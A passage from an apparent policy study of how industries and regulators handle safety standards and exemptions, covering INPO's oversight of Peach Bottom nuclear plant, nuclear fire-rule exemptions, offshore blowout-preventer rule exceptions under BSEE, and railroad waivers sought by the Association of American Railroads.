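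INPO had sent teams to the plant three times in the 16 months before the shutdown, and Pate's chronology mentions no report of sleeping from those visits. The teams had correctly identified weak supervision, but operators who know that inspectors are coming can stay awake during the visit. When the company later interviewed staff, they alleged that there had been video games and rubber-band fights, and that everybody in the control room had once been asleep.

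At Everett's request, INPO formed a panel of five industry advisers to help with the recovery. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the company's board that its recovery plan might well persuade the NRC to allow a restart, but that the improvements would probably not last because head office had not changed. The advisers agreed. In September INPO rated the plant 5 again. Everett's company announced a reorganisation. When an INPO team presented more problems in October, Everett asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when the company had just reorganised.

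In a letter of January 1988, Pate blamed head office. He called the operators' behaviour an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. The company had removed operators, supervisors and the plant manager from their jobs, he wrote, but apparently nobody in the corporate organisation had faced consequences. He added that moving the same executives to new positions would not help. He asked the company to give the letter to every board member, the plant's co-owners, its insurer and the most senior officials at the NRC.

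Austin told the NRC that senior management accepted full responsibility, though he thought the letter raised no new substantive issues. In the second part of Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station*, Everett told employees that the plan's main themes were plant leadership and station culture. Joseph Paquette had replaced Everett as chairman and chief executive by the time the company reported to the NRC's commissioners on its readiness to restart the plant. In 1988 the agency penalised both the company and some of its employees. The company's penalty was the largest ever for a utility at that time (NRC, 1988). The first reactor restarted in 1989.

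Rees treats the case as evidence that the industry could turn on one of its own chief executives, but it did so very late. INPO had known of serious problems for more than two years before the shutdown, but a bad rating and a private letter did the company little harm. In terms of the compliance condition, detection was good, at least for the general problem, but the sanction was too small. Pate took his case to the board only after the NRC's order had kept two reactors from earning money. Rees stresses that INPO's authority depended on the regulator standing behind it.

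The company had said its troubles were confined to one plant and pointed to its newer plant, Limerick, which was doing well. Both the NRC and INPO rejected this explanation. INPO's role still mattered because it could compare the company's management with that of other utilities and tell the directors, who could replace senior managers, that those managers were at fault.

### The insurer's position

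Pate wanted a copy to go to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which insures nuclear plants against property damage. In 1984 NEIL had required Philadelphia Electric, as a condition of cover, to direct INPO to send NEIL every evaluation report. An insurer can use such reports to raise premiums or refuse cover. Because the NRC requires utilities to carry property insurance, a refusal could threaten a plant's right to operate.

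Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains when this kind of pressure reduces harm. Insurance weakens a company's reason to be careful, because the insurer pays for accidents. The insurer can counteract this by monitoring the company, basing its premium on its own risk or requiring safety practices. Insurance makes the company safer overall only if these efforts outweigh the carelessness it encourages. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company and applies the argument to AI developers, expects insurance to work best for catastrophic accidents, where other market pressures are weak.

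Nuclear accidents fit this description, but the Peach Bottom papers do not show that the insurer, NEIL, had much effect. NEIL was entitled to the evaluations from November 1984, and Pate lists no action it took before the shutdown. It may have raised the premium or complained privately. NEIL is also a mutual insurer, owned by the utilities it covers. Those utilities share the losses, so they have a strong interest in each other's safety, but a mutual does not provide the independent judgment of an outside gatekeeper.

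The government also made exceptions to its insurance requirement. NRC's *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station, Units 2 and 3* (1988) is an environmental assessment for a temporary exemption from part of the property insurance rule's timetable. The exemption covered the two Peach Bottom reactors, which were still shut down, and Limerick.

### Performance, and the hole at Davis-Besse

American reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90 percent by 2002. Over roughly the same period, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from around seven a year per reactor to fewer than one. The NRC placed 85 of the 94 operating reactors in its highest performance category for 2024, according to Nuclear News' *Annual NRC assessments issued to U.S. nuclear plants* (2025).

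INPO probably contributed to this improvement, since it gave managers detailed advice on the things that improved, but it is hard to say how much. Every nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as they did in the chemical industry. The NRC also tightened its own requirements after Three Mile Island, and the closure of some poor performers in the 1990s raised the industry average. Ownership changed too, and the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10 percent increase in operating efficiency, mostly because reactors had fewer and shorter outages.

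Output is also an imperfect guide to safety, because a plant can run without interruption while a defect grows. This happened at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the valve had stuck in 1977. In August 2001 the NRC warned utilities about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, and wanted the most susceptible plants to inspect them by the end of December. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for the refuelling shutdown at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down sooner, but then agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002.

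In March, workers repairing the nozzles found a hole the size of a football in the lid. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a crack and eaten away more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held the water in. The plant did not run again for two years.

The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that much of the decision was driven by the wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant, although the law required only that it lack reasonable assurance of safety. This shifted the burden of proof from the company to the regulator. FirstEnergy in effect received a waiver of about six weeks, even though nobody had properly inspected the part of the reactor in doubt.

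Six weeks made little difference to the size of the hole, since the acid had been corroding the lid for years. Rust and boric acid had clogged air filters inside the building so badly that workers were changing them every other day. INPO's teams also evaluated the plant during those years, and its owner kept it running. Both the peer inspectors and the government regulator missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse, though the two can be a strong combination when one catches what the other misses.

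### A fire rule for plants already built

Before the Browns Ferry fire, the regulator usually accepted a plant's fire protection if it followed the standards of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private standards body, and had an acceptable rating from a large fire insurer. These requirements were much like those for a coal-fired plant. On 22 March 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at Browns Ferry set fire to some electrical cables. The fire burned for seven hours, impaired the reactor's cooling and damaged more than 1,600 cables, more than 600 of them important to safety. Neither the industry nor the NRC had fully understood that a fire could threaten a plant's ability to shut its reactor down safely.

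In 1980 the NRC issued a fire rule known as Appendix R. It required plants to keep at least one set of the cables and equipment needed for a safe shutdown free from fire damage. If a main set and its backup were in the same area, a plant could separate them in one of three ways:

- more than 20 feet of space with nothing combustible in between, plus fire detectors and automatic sprinklers or similar equipment;
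- a barrier that could withstand fire for three hours;
- a barrier that could withstand fire for one hour, plus detectors and automatic suppression.

Appendix R applied to reactors that were running before 1979, and the NRC put similar conditions into the licences of newer ones. A plant that could not comply could apply for an exemption by showing that its existing or alternative protection was equally safe. Newer plants applied for "deviations" from their licences on much the same grounds. Both were forms of alternative compliance, and the applicant formally bore the burden of proof.

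By 2001 the NRC had granted over 900 exemptions from the fire rules, according to *Nuclear Safety* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. That is almost nine for each of the 104 reactors then in operation. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012) also gives a figure of more than 900, as of April 2012. The NRC stopped tracking exemptions in 2001 because fewer plants were asking for them, so the later figure may not be a fresh count.

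The number of exemptions also understates how far plants departed from the rule. Many exemptions allowed "operator manual actions", in which a worker responds to the effects of a fire by hand, such as by stopping a malfunctioning pump, instead of a wall or wrapping protecting the pump's cables. One exemption could cover many such actions. Officials at one site told GAO they relied on 584 manual actions under 15 exemptions, an average of about 39 each. At another, workers would have to carry out more than 20 actions within 25 minutes of a fire.

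### Why plants asked, and why the NRC agreed

Much of the demand for exemptions came from the timing of the rule. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Fire Protection*, about half the country's nuclear plants were already built or nearly finished when the rule took effect. Keeping two sets of cables 20 feet apart is easy when designing a plant, but moving them in a finished building is expensive. The NRC argues that strict compliance would have forced owners to rebuild parts of their plants for negligible gains in safety, and says it granted exemptions only after thorough review.

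Many plants had protected their cables with Thermo-Lag, a fire-resistant wrap that failed fire tests in the late 1980s. In 1992 the NRC's inspector general found that the agency and the utilities had accepted falsified test results for it. Most of the plants that used manual actions adopted them after this failure, replacing a wrap that should have worked by itself with steps that depended on a person reaching the right valve in time.

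Some of this relief never went through the formal process. Plant officials told GAO that NRC staff had approved some manual actions orally, and that plants had sometimes copied actions approved elsewhere. Inspectors who thought an action was safe might not cite the plant for it. The NRC still maintained that unapproved actions had violated the rule since it took effect.

In 2005 the NRC proposed to settle the matter by allowing reliable manual actions wherever a plant also had automatic fire detection and suppression. Utilities objected to paying for the suppression equipment. Officials at one reactor estimated that this and other proposed rules could cost them $12 million, and expected the industry to respond with many new exemption requests. The NRC withdrew the proposal in 2006 and told plants to apply for exemptions or modify their buildings by March 2009.

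The best evidence in defence of the exemptions is the record since Browns Ferry. Plants reported 125 fires between 1995 and 2007, and none of them threatened a safe shutdown. That is reassuring about ordinary fires, though many broke out in areas that had nothing to do with shutting down a reactor. It is weaker evidence about the exemptions, which matter only when a fire reaches the cables and workers have to perform the manual actions. Experts likewise told GAO that there was little real data for predicting fire risk because there had been so few serious fires.

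### Temporary measures that lasted for years

When a fire barrier or detector is defective, a plant can take a temporary precaution without asking the NRC first. Usually it posts a fire watch, a worker who stays in the area or walks through it regularly looking for signs of fire. One plant that GAO visited had used fire watches to compensate for faulty seals for more than five years. The NRC wanted prompt repairs but set no limit on how long a plant could take.

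The NRC says that temporary fire measures lasted because of questions about how to interpret its rules, not because safety equipment had degraded or failed. That explanation does not fit the faulty seals, or the fire watches that plants introduced when their cable wraps failed tests. It is more convincing for a problem with short circuits. The NRC had allowed plants to assume that a fire would set off unwanted equipment movements one at a time, but tests in 2001 showed that several could happen at once. While the industry and the NRC argued for years over what to do, the NRC suspended enforcement on the issue, which excused every plant without the need for exemptions.

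GAO recommended in 2008 that the NRC define how long temporary measures could last. The NRC did not, but it began collecting data on measures more than 18 months old. GAO reported that the number of plant areas relying on such measures rose between June and December 2011. Officials thought work on the short-circuit problem explained the increase but had not done the analysis to confirm it.

In 2008, the NRC had no central record of exemptions, manual actions or temporary measures, which made them difficult to track. Its regional officials told GAO that the paperwork made fire safety hard to inspect, and one commissioner called the result a "patchwork of requirements". The agency completed a database of fire exemptions in December 2009, according to GAO, almost 30 years after it issued the rule.

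### NFPA 805 as another way to comply

The NFPA approved a new standard for existing reactors, NFPA 805, in January 2001. The NRC's staff had helped write it, and in 2004 the agency incorporated it by reference, with some exceptions, as a voluntary alternative to Appendix R.

NFPA 805 sets safety goals and lets a plant use calculations to show that it meets them. Engineers model how a fire would grow in a particular room, what it would damage, and how likely that damage is to lead to an accident. The plant can then spend more on the most dangerous rooms and less on the others. Experts from other utilities and consulting firms may review the risk assessment before the NRC decides whether to amend the plant's licence. Some experts warned GAO that regulators would find these assessments difficult to review and harder to enforce than a fixed distance between cables.

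To encourage plants to switch to the new standard, the NRC held back on penalties for fire violations that the plants found or were correcting during the transition. Critics saw this as continued leniency. ISHN's *Scientists demand enforcement of nuclear power fire safety regulations* reports their complaint that 46 reactors were operating in violation of the fire rules while the agency granted extensions. About the same number had committed to the new standard, so the critics were probably counting the plants in transition.

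In 2012, operators of 47 reactors at 29 plants planned to switch to the standard, while 57 reactors stayed with the old rule. Every operator GAO contacted that was keeping the old rule gave cost as a reason. The NRC considered making the standard compulsory but doubted that it could show a large enough gain in safety. It also regarded plants that met the old rule as safe, including those that met it through exemptions. By May 2019 the NRC had amended the licences of 43 reactors. It has approved 27 fire programmes under the standard, starting with Shearon Harris in North Carolina in 2010. It expects no more plants to apply.

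A plant that switches to NFPA 805 does not need exemptions from requirements that no longer apply to it. Officials at one site with two reactors expected to eliminate more than 1,200 manual actions, so the effect could be large. But the NRC describes the benefit as a reduced need for future exemptions and does not say how many existing exemptions the switch ended. More than half the reactors running in 2012 stayed under the old rule and kept their exemptions.

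A plant can shorten its list of exemptions without adding the protection it once lacked. Some plants did add protection, including one that was building a separate control facility from which operators could shut down the reactors if a fire disabled the main circuits. Nuclear Engineering International reports that engineers at Shearon Harris enlarged an area near the chillers that had to stay clear of combustible material, but also found that the new standard did not require some of the plant's existing detection and suppression systems. Plants under NFPA 805 can also settle very low-risk questions without the NRC's prior approval, so some decisions that would once have needed a public exemption can now stay in the company's own files.

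## Offshore drilling: blowout-preventer standards and the exemptions granted

In 2016 the federal offshore drilling regulator made an oil industry standard on blowout preventers legally binding and added stricter requirements of its own. Over the next 20 months it approved almost 1,700 exceptions. In 2019 it revised parts of the rule, including the testing provisions, to which it had granted the most exceptions. These changes took three years, whereas in nuclear power more than two decades passed between the fire rule and the standard that gave plants another way to comply.

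### What a blowout preventer does

Drillers keep oil and gas out of an unfinished well by filling it with a heavy fluid called mud. If the mud is too light, oil or gas pushes into the well, and if the crew cannot stop the flow, the well blows out. A blowout preventer is a stack of large valves on top of the well. In deep water, the stack usually sits on the seabed. Some valves close around the drill pipe, while others, called shear rams, cut through the pipe so the well can be sealed. Bottles of pressurised fluid drive the valves, and emergency systems can close the well even if the preventer loses its connection to the rig.

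A blowout preventer may go unused for months and then have to work immediately, so crews test it regularly. In a function test, they open and close the valves. In a pressure test, they close a valve and pump fluid against it to see whether it holds. Testing takes time on an expensive rig and wears the equipment, so companies and regulators argue over how often to do it.

On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig. The blowout preventer failed to seal the well. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the Gulf for almost three months.

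### A standard-setter that lobbies

API, whose committees wrote the refinery fatigue standard, also writes most of the American oil industry's drilling standards. It is also the industry's main lobbyist and spent more than $4.8 million on federal lobbying in 2010, according to Facing South's *The challenge of reforming the oil industry's safety culture* (2011).

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, credited the American Petroleum Institute (API) with long technical experience but concluded that its lobbying compromised its role in setting drilling safety standards. One industry representative told the commission that API's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily reach. The Interior Department had adopted many API standards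 as regulations, so weaknesses in those standards could carry over into federal rules. When the Macondo well blew out, federal rules had no meaningful requirements for cementing a well or for the negative-pressure test, which checks whether oil or gas can leak in when the crew lowers the pressure inside the well.

The commission based its criticism of the standards on conversations with industry officials, which are weaker evidence than a direct comparison of API's standards with the best companies' practice. Its evidence about lobbying is stronger. For years API led the opposition to a federal rule requiring every offshore company to have a complete safety management system. Britain had had a similar requirement for almost two decades, and many companies in the Gulf already worked under it in the North Sea. API had itself published a voluntary version in 1993, so it objected mainly to making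 such systems mandatory. The US government did so only after the Macondo blowout.

The commission also found that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the rate per hour worked of those in European waters. Many of the same companies operated in both places, and the commission attributed the gap to differences in regulation and safety culture.

API replied on the day the report came out. Erik Milito, its director for exploration and production, accused the commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry" after reviewing one accident (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*). His objection is fair as a response to blaming every driller for BP's mistakes, but the fatality figures covered six years before the accident, and API's opposition to the safety management rule was older still.

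The commission wanted the industry to set up a body like INPO, the nuclear utilities' inspectorate, to supplement government oversight. It expected difficulties, because oil companies use varied and often secret technology on rigs that move from place to place, and executives worried about antitrust claims. It still thought the new body had to operate apart from API, which it called "culturally ill-suited" to lead a safety revolution.

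The industry chose API anyway, and in 2011 API opened the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation. *Compromised API Set for Key Safety Role*, from Oil Change International, a group that campaigns against fossil fuels, had described the plan soon after the commission reported. The centre focuses on companies' safety management systems and audits of them. It does not issue drilling permits, so decisions about exemptions stayed with the government.

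### Standard 53 becomes part of a federal rule

API published Standard 53 in November 2012, replacing an earlier recommended practice. It covers installing, maintaining and testing blowout preventers and reporting failures. In April 2016 the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the Interior Department agency that regulates offshore safety, issued the Well Control Rule, which had 342 provisions. The rule, most of which took effect on 28 July 2016, incorporated Standard 53 by reference.

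BSEE also went beyond the standard in several ways:

- Standard 53 allows up to 21 days between pressure tests of a preventer, but the rule required them every 14 days.
- Companies would have to use outside verifiers approved by BSEE to check that preventers were fit for a particular well.
- Companies had to monitor certain wells from shore with live data.
- Drillers had to keep the mud at least half a pound per gallon lighter than the density that would fracture the rock. This gap is called the drilling margin.

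Critics told the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) that incorporating industry standards into its rules let the oil industry regulate itself. In the preamble to its revised rule, BSEE (2019) answered that it evaluates a standard before citing it, enforces it like any other regulation, and can override parts of it. These powers do limit the industry's control, and BSEE used them to impose the 14-day requirement. But drilling companies could ask BSEE for relief from the requirements it had added, one permit at a time.

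### Nearly 1,700 approvals

Using figures that BSEE had released under the Freedom of Information Act, Politico reported in February 2019 that the agency had approved 1,679 exceptions between 1 August 2016 and 21 March 2018. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *DOI Lets Offshore Oil Companies Off the Hook from Safety Testing* (2019) repeats that total, and The Maritime Executive's *BSEE Issued Hundreds of Waivers for Well Safety Rules* (2019) rounds it to about 1,700. Both took the figure from Politico, so they do not independently confirm it.

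The figures showed how many times BSEE had granted relief from each provision. Politico described the main groups:

| Requirement | Exceptions approved |
|---|---|
| How often and how long to test blowout preventers, and which parts to inspect | More than a third of the total (at least 560) |
| Strength and testing of the well's steel casing | 192 |
| Technical standards that rig operators had to follow | 168 |
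| Amount and strength of cement around the casing | 156 |
| Stopping work to evaluate a well after more than 30 days without casing tests | 119 |
| No welding while oil and gas flow through the rig | 18 |

These groups account for at least 1,213 approvals, leaving up to 466 others. Dozens of those concerned the requirement to alert BSEE's managers before using equipment or procedures that the rule did not mention. The exceptions mostly involved 53 provisions, or about 15 percent of the rule.

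The count gives equal weight to very different decisions. One approval might let a company use a newer gauge, while another might let it skip a test. Only 18 of the approvals were for welding, but they involved an obvious danger. In 2012 three people died in an explosion on a Gulf platform owned by Black Elk Energy, and BSEE blamed welding near flammable gas.

Companies applied for roughly 1,300 drilling permits in the Gulf during the same 20 months, so BSEE approved about 1.3 exceptions per application. The number may have varied widely between wells, but BSEE did not disclose which companies had received approvals, when or why. In March 2019, Democrats on the House Natural Resources Committee were still asking for unredacted permits.

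BSEE's figures show that the practice began before the Trump administration, which those Democrats blamed for it. *Democrats grill offshore drilling safety agency on permit waivers*, a Politico article reprinted by House Natural Resources Committee Democrats, reports that BSEE counted nearly 700 approvals in President Obama's last six months and 960 in President Trump's first 14 months. The monthly average was about 115 under Obama and 69 under Trump.

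Other accounts are hard to reconcile with these figures. Brian Salerno, who directed BSEE under Obama, thought it unlikely that the agency had granted many exceptions to such a new rule, and could not recall any for preventer testing. An industry lawyer recalled that requests began a few months after the rule took effect and then increased. BSEE did not release the dated records needed to resolve the discrepancy. If its count is right, even the administration that wrote the rule frequently granted companies exceptions to it.

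### Did the alternatives provide equal safety?

BSEE rejected the word "waiver". According to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats accuse Interior of helping companies evade offshore drilling safety rules*, Doug Morris, who ran BSEE's offshore regulatory programme, told the House committee that the agency had approved requests for alternative compliance and that its regional offices had reviewed them carefully. He said that companies had to prove their proposals met or exceeded BSEE's standards, and that the industry was improving its technology faster than the agency could write rules for it.

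The regulations require proof of equal safety when a company proposes an alternative procedure or piece of equipment. They also allow "departures" from operating requirements, with no explicit test of equal safety. A BSEE spokeswoman treated departures, variances and alternative compliance as different names for the same approvals, and the published total of 1,679 does not separate them. The equal-safety test therefore may not have applied to every approval in that total.

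Equal safety is easier to show for some requirements than for others. An engineer can test a new valve next to an old one, but to show that testing a preventer every 21 days keeps it as reliable as testing it every 14, a company would need failure rates from many preventers on each schedule. BSEE acknowledged in 2019 that its 2016 analysis of the two intervals had offered few conclusions based on data. If the agency had too little evidence to choose between the intervals for the whole industry, its district engineers could hardly have proved them equal for one well and would have had to rely on judgment. The published figures do not show how many of the testing approvals concerned the interval, rather than the length of a test or the parts inspected.

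The number of refusals would also help show how strict the reviews were. If BSEE approved nearly all requests, the review may have been a formality. BSEE told Politico that it did not track requests, so nobody could calculate the approval rate. Lois Epstein, an engineer at the conservation group the Wilderness Society, asked whether the agency had denied any.

Approvals may also have encouraged more applications. Larry Nettles, a lawyer at a firm that advises energy companies, told Politico that after a few large companies had succeeded, others thought, "Hey, maybe we should, too." This could have happened even if every approval was justified, because companies learn from competitors which requests are worth making. But if engineers began to treat earlier approvals as precedents, later applicants may have needed less evidence of their own.

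In a complaint filed by the legal organisation Democracy Forward (2019), the environmental group Healthy Gulf alleged that BSEE had replaced individual review with a secret policy, using an unpublished rule to grant hundreds of waivers, and probably thousands, especially from the testing requirements. In December 2020, API asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that there had been no change in regulation to challenge, according to Law360's *HEALTHY GULF v. DAVID BERNHARDT, SECRETARY OF THE INTERIOR et al*.

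Healthy Gulf dropped the case in May 2021, after BSEE wrote to it under the Biden administration, so the court never ruled on whether a secret policy had existed. The Hill's *Interior Department says it has returned to Obama-era enforcement of offshore drilling* quotes the letter, in which the acting director said BSEE decided each request individually, using the regulations and its "experience evaluating similar requests". That wording still allowed past approvals to influence new ones.

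### Relief leads to revision

While BSEE was approving exceptions, the Trump administration ordered it to review the rule. In 2017 two presidential orders and one from the Interior Secretary directed the agency to look for unnecessary burdens on energy production. BSEE proposed changes in May 2018 and issued the final version a year later, revising or adding to 71 of the original 342 provisions.

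The exceptions helped determine what BSEE reconsidered. A spokeswoman told Politico that the administration preferred not to manage drilling risk through individual approvals, so it had reviewed the provisions companies were getting relief from. BSEE confirmed in the final rule that it had examined lists of the alternatives and departures it had granted.

Kevin Hern, a Republican congressman, called the nearly 1,700 approvals clear evidence that the rule's demands were unrealistic. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that sued over the revision, thought it ridiculous for BSEE to cite its own waivers as evidence for changing the rule, according to The Maritime Executive's *Suit Filed Over Well Control Rule Repeal*. The number of approvals is consistent with both interpretations, and safety results from the wells with exceptions would have been better evidence.

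BSEE had few results to draw on when it considered how often blowout preventers should be pressure-tested. Oil companies wanted the 21-day interval in Standard 53, which BSEE had considered in 2016 before deciding to keep 14 days. In 2018 it asked for comments on intervals of 7, 14 and 21 days. Supporters of the longer interval said that it was already used abroad and in onshore drilling in Texas, and that frequent pressure tests wore out the equipment. Opponents replied that the agency had no new data to justify a change.

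BSEE did obtain some evidence on testing preventers every 21 days instead of every 14. Regulators in Brazil, Britain, Denmark and the Netherlands told it that they allowed 21 days between tests. One commenter compared two rigs with similar preventers, one tested every 14 days in the Gulf and the other every 21 days overseas, and found no loss of reliability. That is encouraging, but two rigs are too few to detect a modest increase in a rare failure. BSEE also cited reports of 1,129 preventer failures and other problems in 2017. Wear and tear was the most common root cause, at 53.6 percent, but that figure does not show how much of the wear came from testing.

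In the end BSEE kept 14 days as the default interval between tests but allowed companies to apply for 21, the industry's preferred interval, under published conditions. An applicant must have a monitoring plan that continuously reads the preventer's sensors and identifies recurring faults, and must send BSEE the data every quarter. The revised rule improved on the earlier exceptions in that companies using the longer interval would produce evidence about whether it worked. *Trump Administration Pulls Punches in Drilling Safety Rollback*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that the Interior Department expected the revision to save more than $1.5 billion over ten years, including $919 million from less frequent tests.

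The 2016 rule's requirement for BSEE-approved verifiers never took effect. It was due to start one year after BSEE published a list of approved organisations, but BSEE never published one, so no company needed an exception. In 2017, API and six other industry groups told Interior officials that they "did not see the need" for this kind of oversight, according to emails described in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Big Oil Wanted Changes To Well Safety Rule. Top Trump Official ‘Agreed.’* The 2019 revision dropped the requirement.

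Companies must still use an independent third party, but they choose it themselves from classification societies (which certify ships and rigs), licensed engineering firms and registered engineers. BSEE argued that it would have approved mostly the same firms, and that its staff could observe them at work and question their certificates. But approval would also have let BSEE remove a careless verifier from the market, and a verifier now depends on the companies it checks for its business.

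BSEE did not always rewrite a requirement after frequently granting relief from it. It had approved many permits with a drilling margin below half a pound per gallon, but in 2019 it kept that figure as the default. A company that wanted a smaller margin still had to justify it, though it could now submit the justification before applying for its permit. The default therefore remained in place where it suited the rock.

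BSEE made a larger concession on what to do when drilling mud leaks into the surrounding rock, which can lead to a blowout. It let companies follow API Bulletin 92L, a guide with flow charts for deciding whether it is safe to drill ahead. API can publish a bulletin without the balanced committee and ballot that are supposed to make industry standards trustworthy, and BSEE acknowledged that this one might not be a consensus document. The agency incorporated it into federal regulations anyway, having concluded that it would not reduce safety.

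The public could object to the rule's revision. BSEE received about 118,000 submissions, most of them near-identical letters opposing the changes, and some of the detailed comments led it to change its proposal. The agency had proposed letting a preventer's two shear rams cut different materials, such as heavy casing for one and wire for the other. Commenters pointed out that if one ram failed, the other might be unable to cut what was in the well. BSEE agreed and kept the requirement that each ram be able to cut everything.

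### The 2023 revision

Under President Biden, BSEE proposed another revision in 2022 and completed it in August 2023. The new version requires a preventer to be able to close and seal the well at all times against the largest inflow the well is designed to withstand. Companies must report equipment failures directly to BSEE and start investigating them within 90 days instead of 120. They must also submit their third-party verifiers' qualifications with the permit application.

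When BSEE cannot send someone to watch certain preventer tests, the company must send it the results within 72 hours. Project On Government Oversight's *POGO Submits Comment to DOI on Offshore Safety Standards* discusses this change, which was in the 2022 proposal. The change gives BSEE more information about tests whose results it would otherwise have to take on trust.

The 2023 revision, made under a new administration, restored some of the oversight that BSEE had removed in 2019, but not the system of approved verifiers. It also kept the main concession on testing, which allowed companies to apply to wait 21 days between pressure tests.

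### What the accident records can show

Offshore accident figures do not show whether the exceptions caused harm. Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Muzzles Own Safety Experts on Offshore Drilling Rule* cites a review of federal data by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, which found that the rate of offshore spills had risen sixfold in two years and worker injuries by more than 20 percent. Earthjustice was suing over the revision, so it had an interest in citing alarming figures. More importantly, the review covered the whole industry and did not compare wells with exceptions to wells without them.

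Project On Government Oversight's *Years After Deepwater Horizon, Drilling Safety Breakdowns Put Offshore Workers at Risk* reports that 18 of the 25 rig operators in the Gulf accounted for the 1,129 blowout-preventer problems in 2017. Crews found 946 of these while the preventers were out of operation, so most were caught before they could endanger a working well. A company that inspects carefully may also report more problems than a careless one.

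The lack of another disaster like Macondo during those 20 months also does not show that the exceptions were safe. The commission listed 79 losses of well control in the Gulf from 1996 to 2009, and none became a major spill. Companies could have concluded from those 14 years that their preventers and procedures were good enough.

A better test would compare preventer failures at wells with and without testing exceptions, allowing for depth, pressure and the age of the equipment. BSEE had the permits that recorded the exceptions, and companies had to report preventer failures, but the published figures do not link the failures to the exceptions.

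## American railroads: an association that writes standards and asks for waivers

American railroads often ask for exceptions as a group, whereas each offshore oil company asked the regulator for its own. The railroads do this through the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the trade association of the large freight railroads. AAR's committees write standards for railroad equipment, and its lawyers petition the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, for relief from federal rules. The equipment standards have force because a railroad can turn away a car that fails them. That check doesn't apply to equipment that stays on a railroad's own property. In 2023, for example, a train derailed in Ohio after passing detectors whose alarm settings the railroad had chosen itself.

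### Why freight cars meet the association's rules

A freight car may travel over several railroads in one trip and belong to none of them, because shippers and leasing companies own many cars. Every railroad on the route depends on wheels, brakes and couplers that somebody else has maintained. Committees of the Association of American Railroads (AAR) therefore write interchange rules, which specify the condition a car must be in when one railroad hands it to the next. A railroad can refuse a car that does not meet these rules, and a car that cannot leave its home tracks earns its owner very little.

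Under the compliance condition, refusing a car counts as a large sanction, and it requires no vote or expulsion. The receiving railroad also has its own reason to inspect cars closely, since any derailment caused by a broken wheel would now happen on its tracks. Chemical companies had neither this sanction nor this incentive when dealing with a careless member of Responsible Care. Each railroad acts as a gatekeeper for other companies' cars, much as browser makers do for website certificates.

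AAR standards can also take the place of federal ones. Federal rules specify a car's "safety appliances", the ladders, handholds, steps and hand brakes that crews use, but do not explicitly cover some modern types of car. AAR's Equipment Engineering Committee set up a task force to fill the gap. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Petition for Waiver of Compliance* (2018), the task force's members came from the large railroads, unions, car builders, private car owners and shippers, and officials from FRA and its Canadian counterpart took part without a vote. The task force wrote Standard S-2044, which has a base standard for all cars and appendices for particular types.

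FRA approved a version of the standard in March 2016. In April 2018 AAR asked it to approve two new appendices, one for side-dump cars, and minor edits to the approved text. FRA published the request and gave the public 45 days to comment. Once FRA approves such a standard, builders of new cars can follow it instead of the federal specifications. The process resembles incorporation by reference, except that the association starts it and supplies the text. FRA keeps control of later changes, since even clarifying edits go back to it for approval. The task force also drew on more interests than the refinery fatigue committee did after its union walked out, though FRA's notice lists only the interests, not how many seats each held.

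### Asking FRA for relief

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) may waive any of its safety rules if it finds that doing so is "in the public interest and consistent with railroad safety". A board of the agency's technical experts decides, and the applicant bears the burden of proof. In a proposal to tighten this procedure, FRA (2024) explained that waivers generally have an end date and that renewal is never automatic. After a waiver has been in effect for six years, FRA reviews it and decides whether to end it, renew it or write it into the regulations.

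In practice, some waivers last much longer. The Long Island Rail Road inspects its track by eye once a week instead of twice, with extra quarterly checks by a measuring car, under a waiver from the 1970s that has no expiry date.

Another long-running request concerns end-of-car cushioning units, hydraulic devices that soften the shock when cars bump together. A federal rule bars a car from service if its unit is leaking "clearly formed droplets". AAR won relief, under a docket that the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) opened in 2013, that lets railroads leave leaking units in place if they still work. In December 2024 it asked for an extension, proposing that a leaking car stay in service if an indicator on the unit shows that it still functions. FRA's *Notice of Petition for Extension of Waiver of Compliance* (2025) summarises AAR's safety argument that workers no longer have to jack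 up cars and replace heavy units needlessly. AAR also said that the industry had avoided unnecessary repairs.

The droplet rule may well be outdated, because a leak is only an indirect sign of failure. But the indicator is an improvement only if it rarely passes a unit that has failed. AAR submitted its assessments of units that indicators had flagged as defective, which can show whether the warnings were right but not how many defective units the indicators missed. FRA took comments until 2 April 2025. By then the docket was more than 11 years old and the droplet rule was still in force, although the six-year review is supposed to consider moving successful waivers into the regulations.

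In May 2023, AAR petitioned for a waiver of federal rules that require railroads to penalise engineers and conductors for certain mistakes. These penalties give a crew that has narrowly avoided an accident a reason to keep quiet. AAR wanted the waiver so that six large railroads, including BNSF, CSX, Norfolk Southern and Amtrak, could join a confidential system that FRA sponsors for reporting such close calls, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Petition for Waiver of Compliance* (2023). The waiver would protect the railroads as well as the employees who reported.

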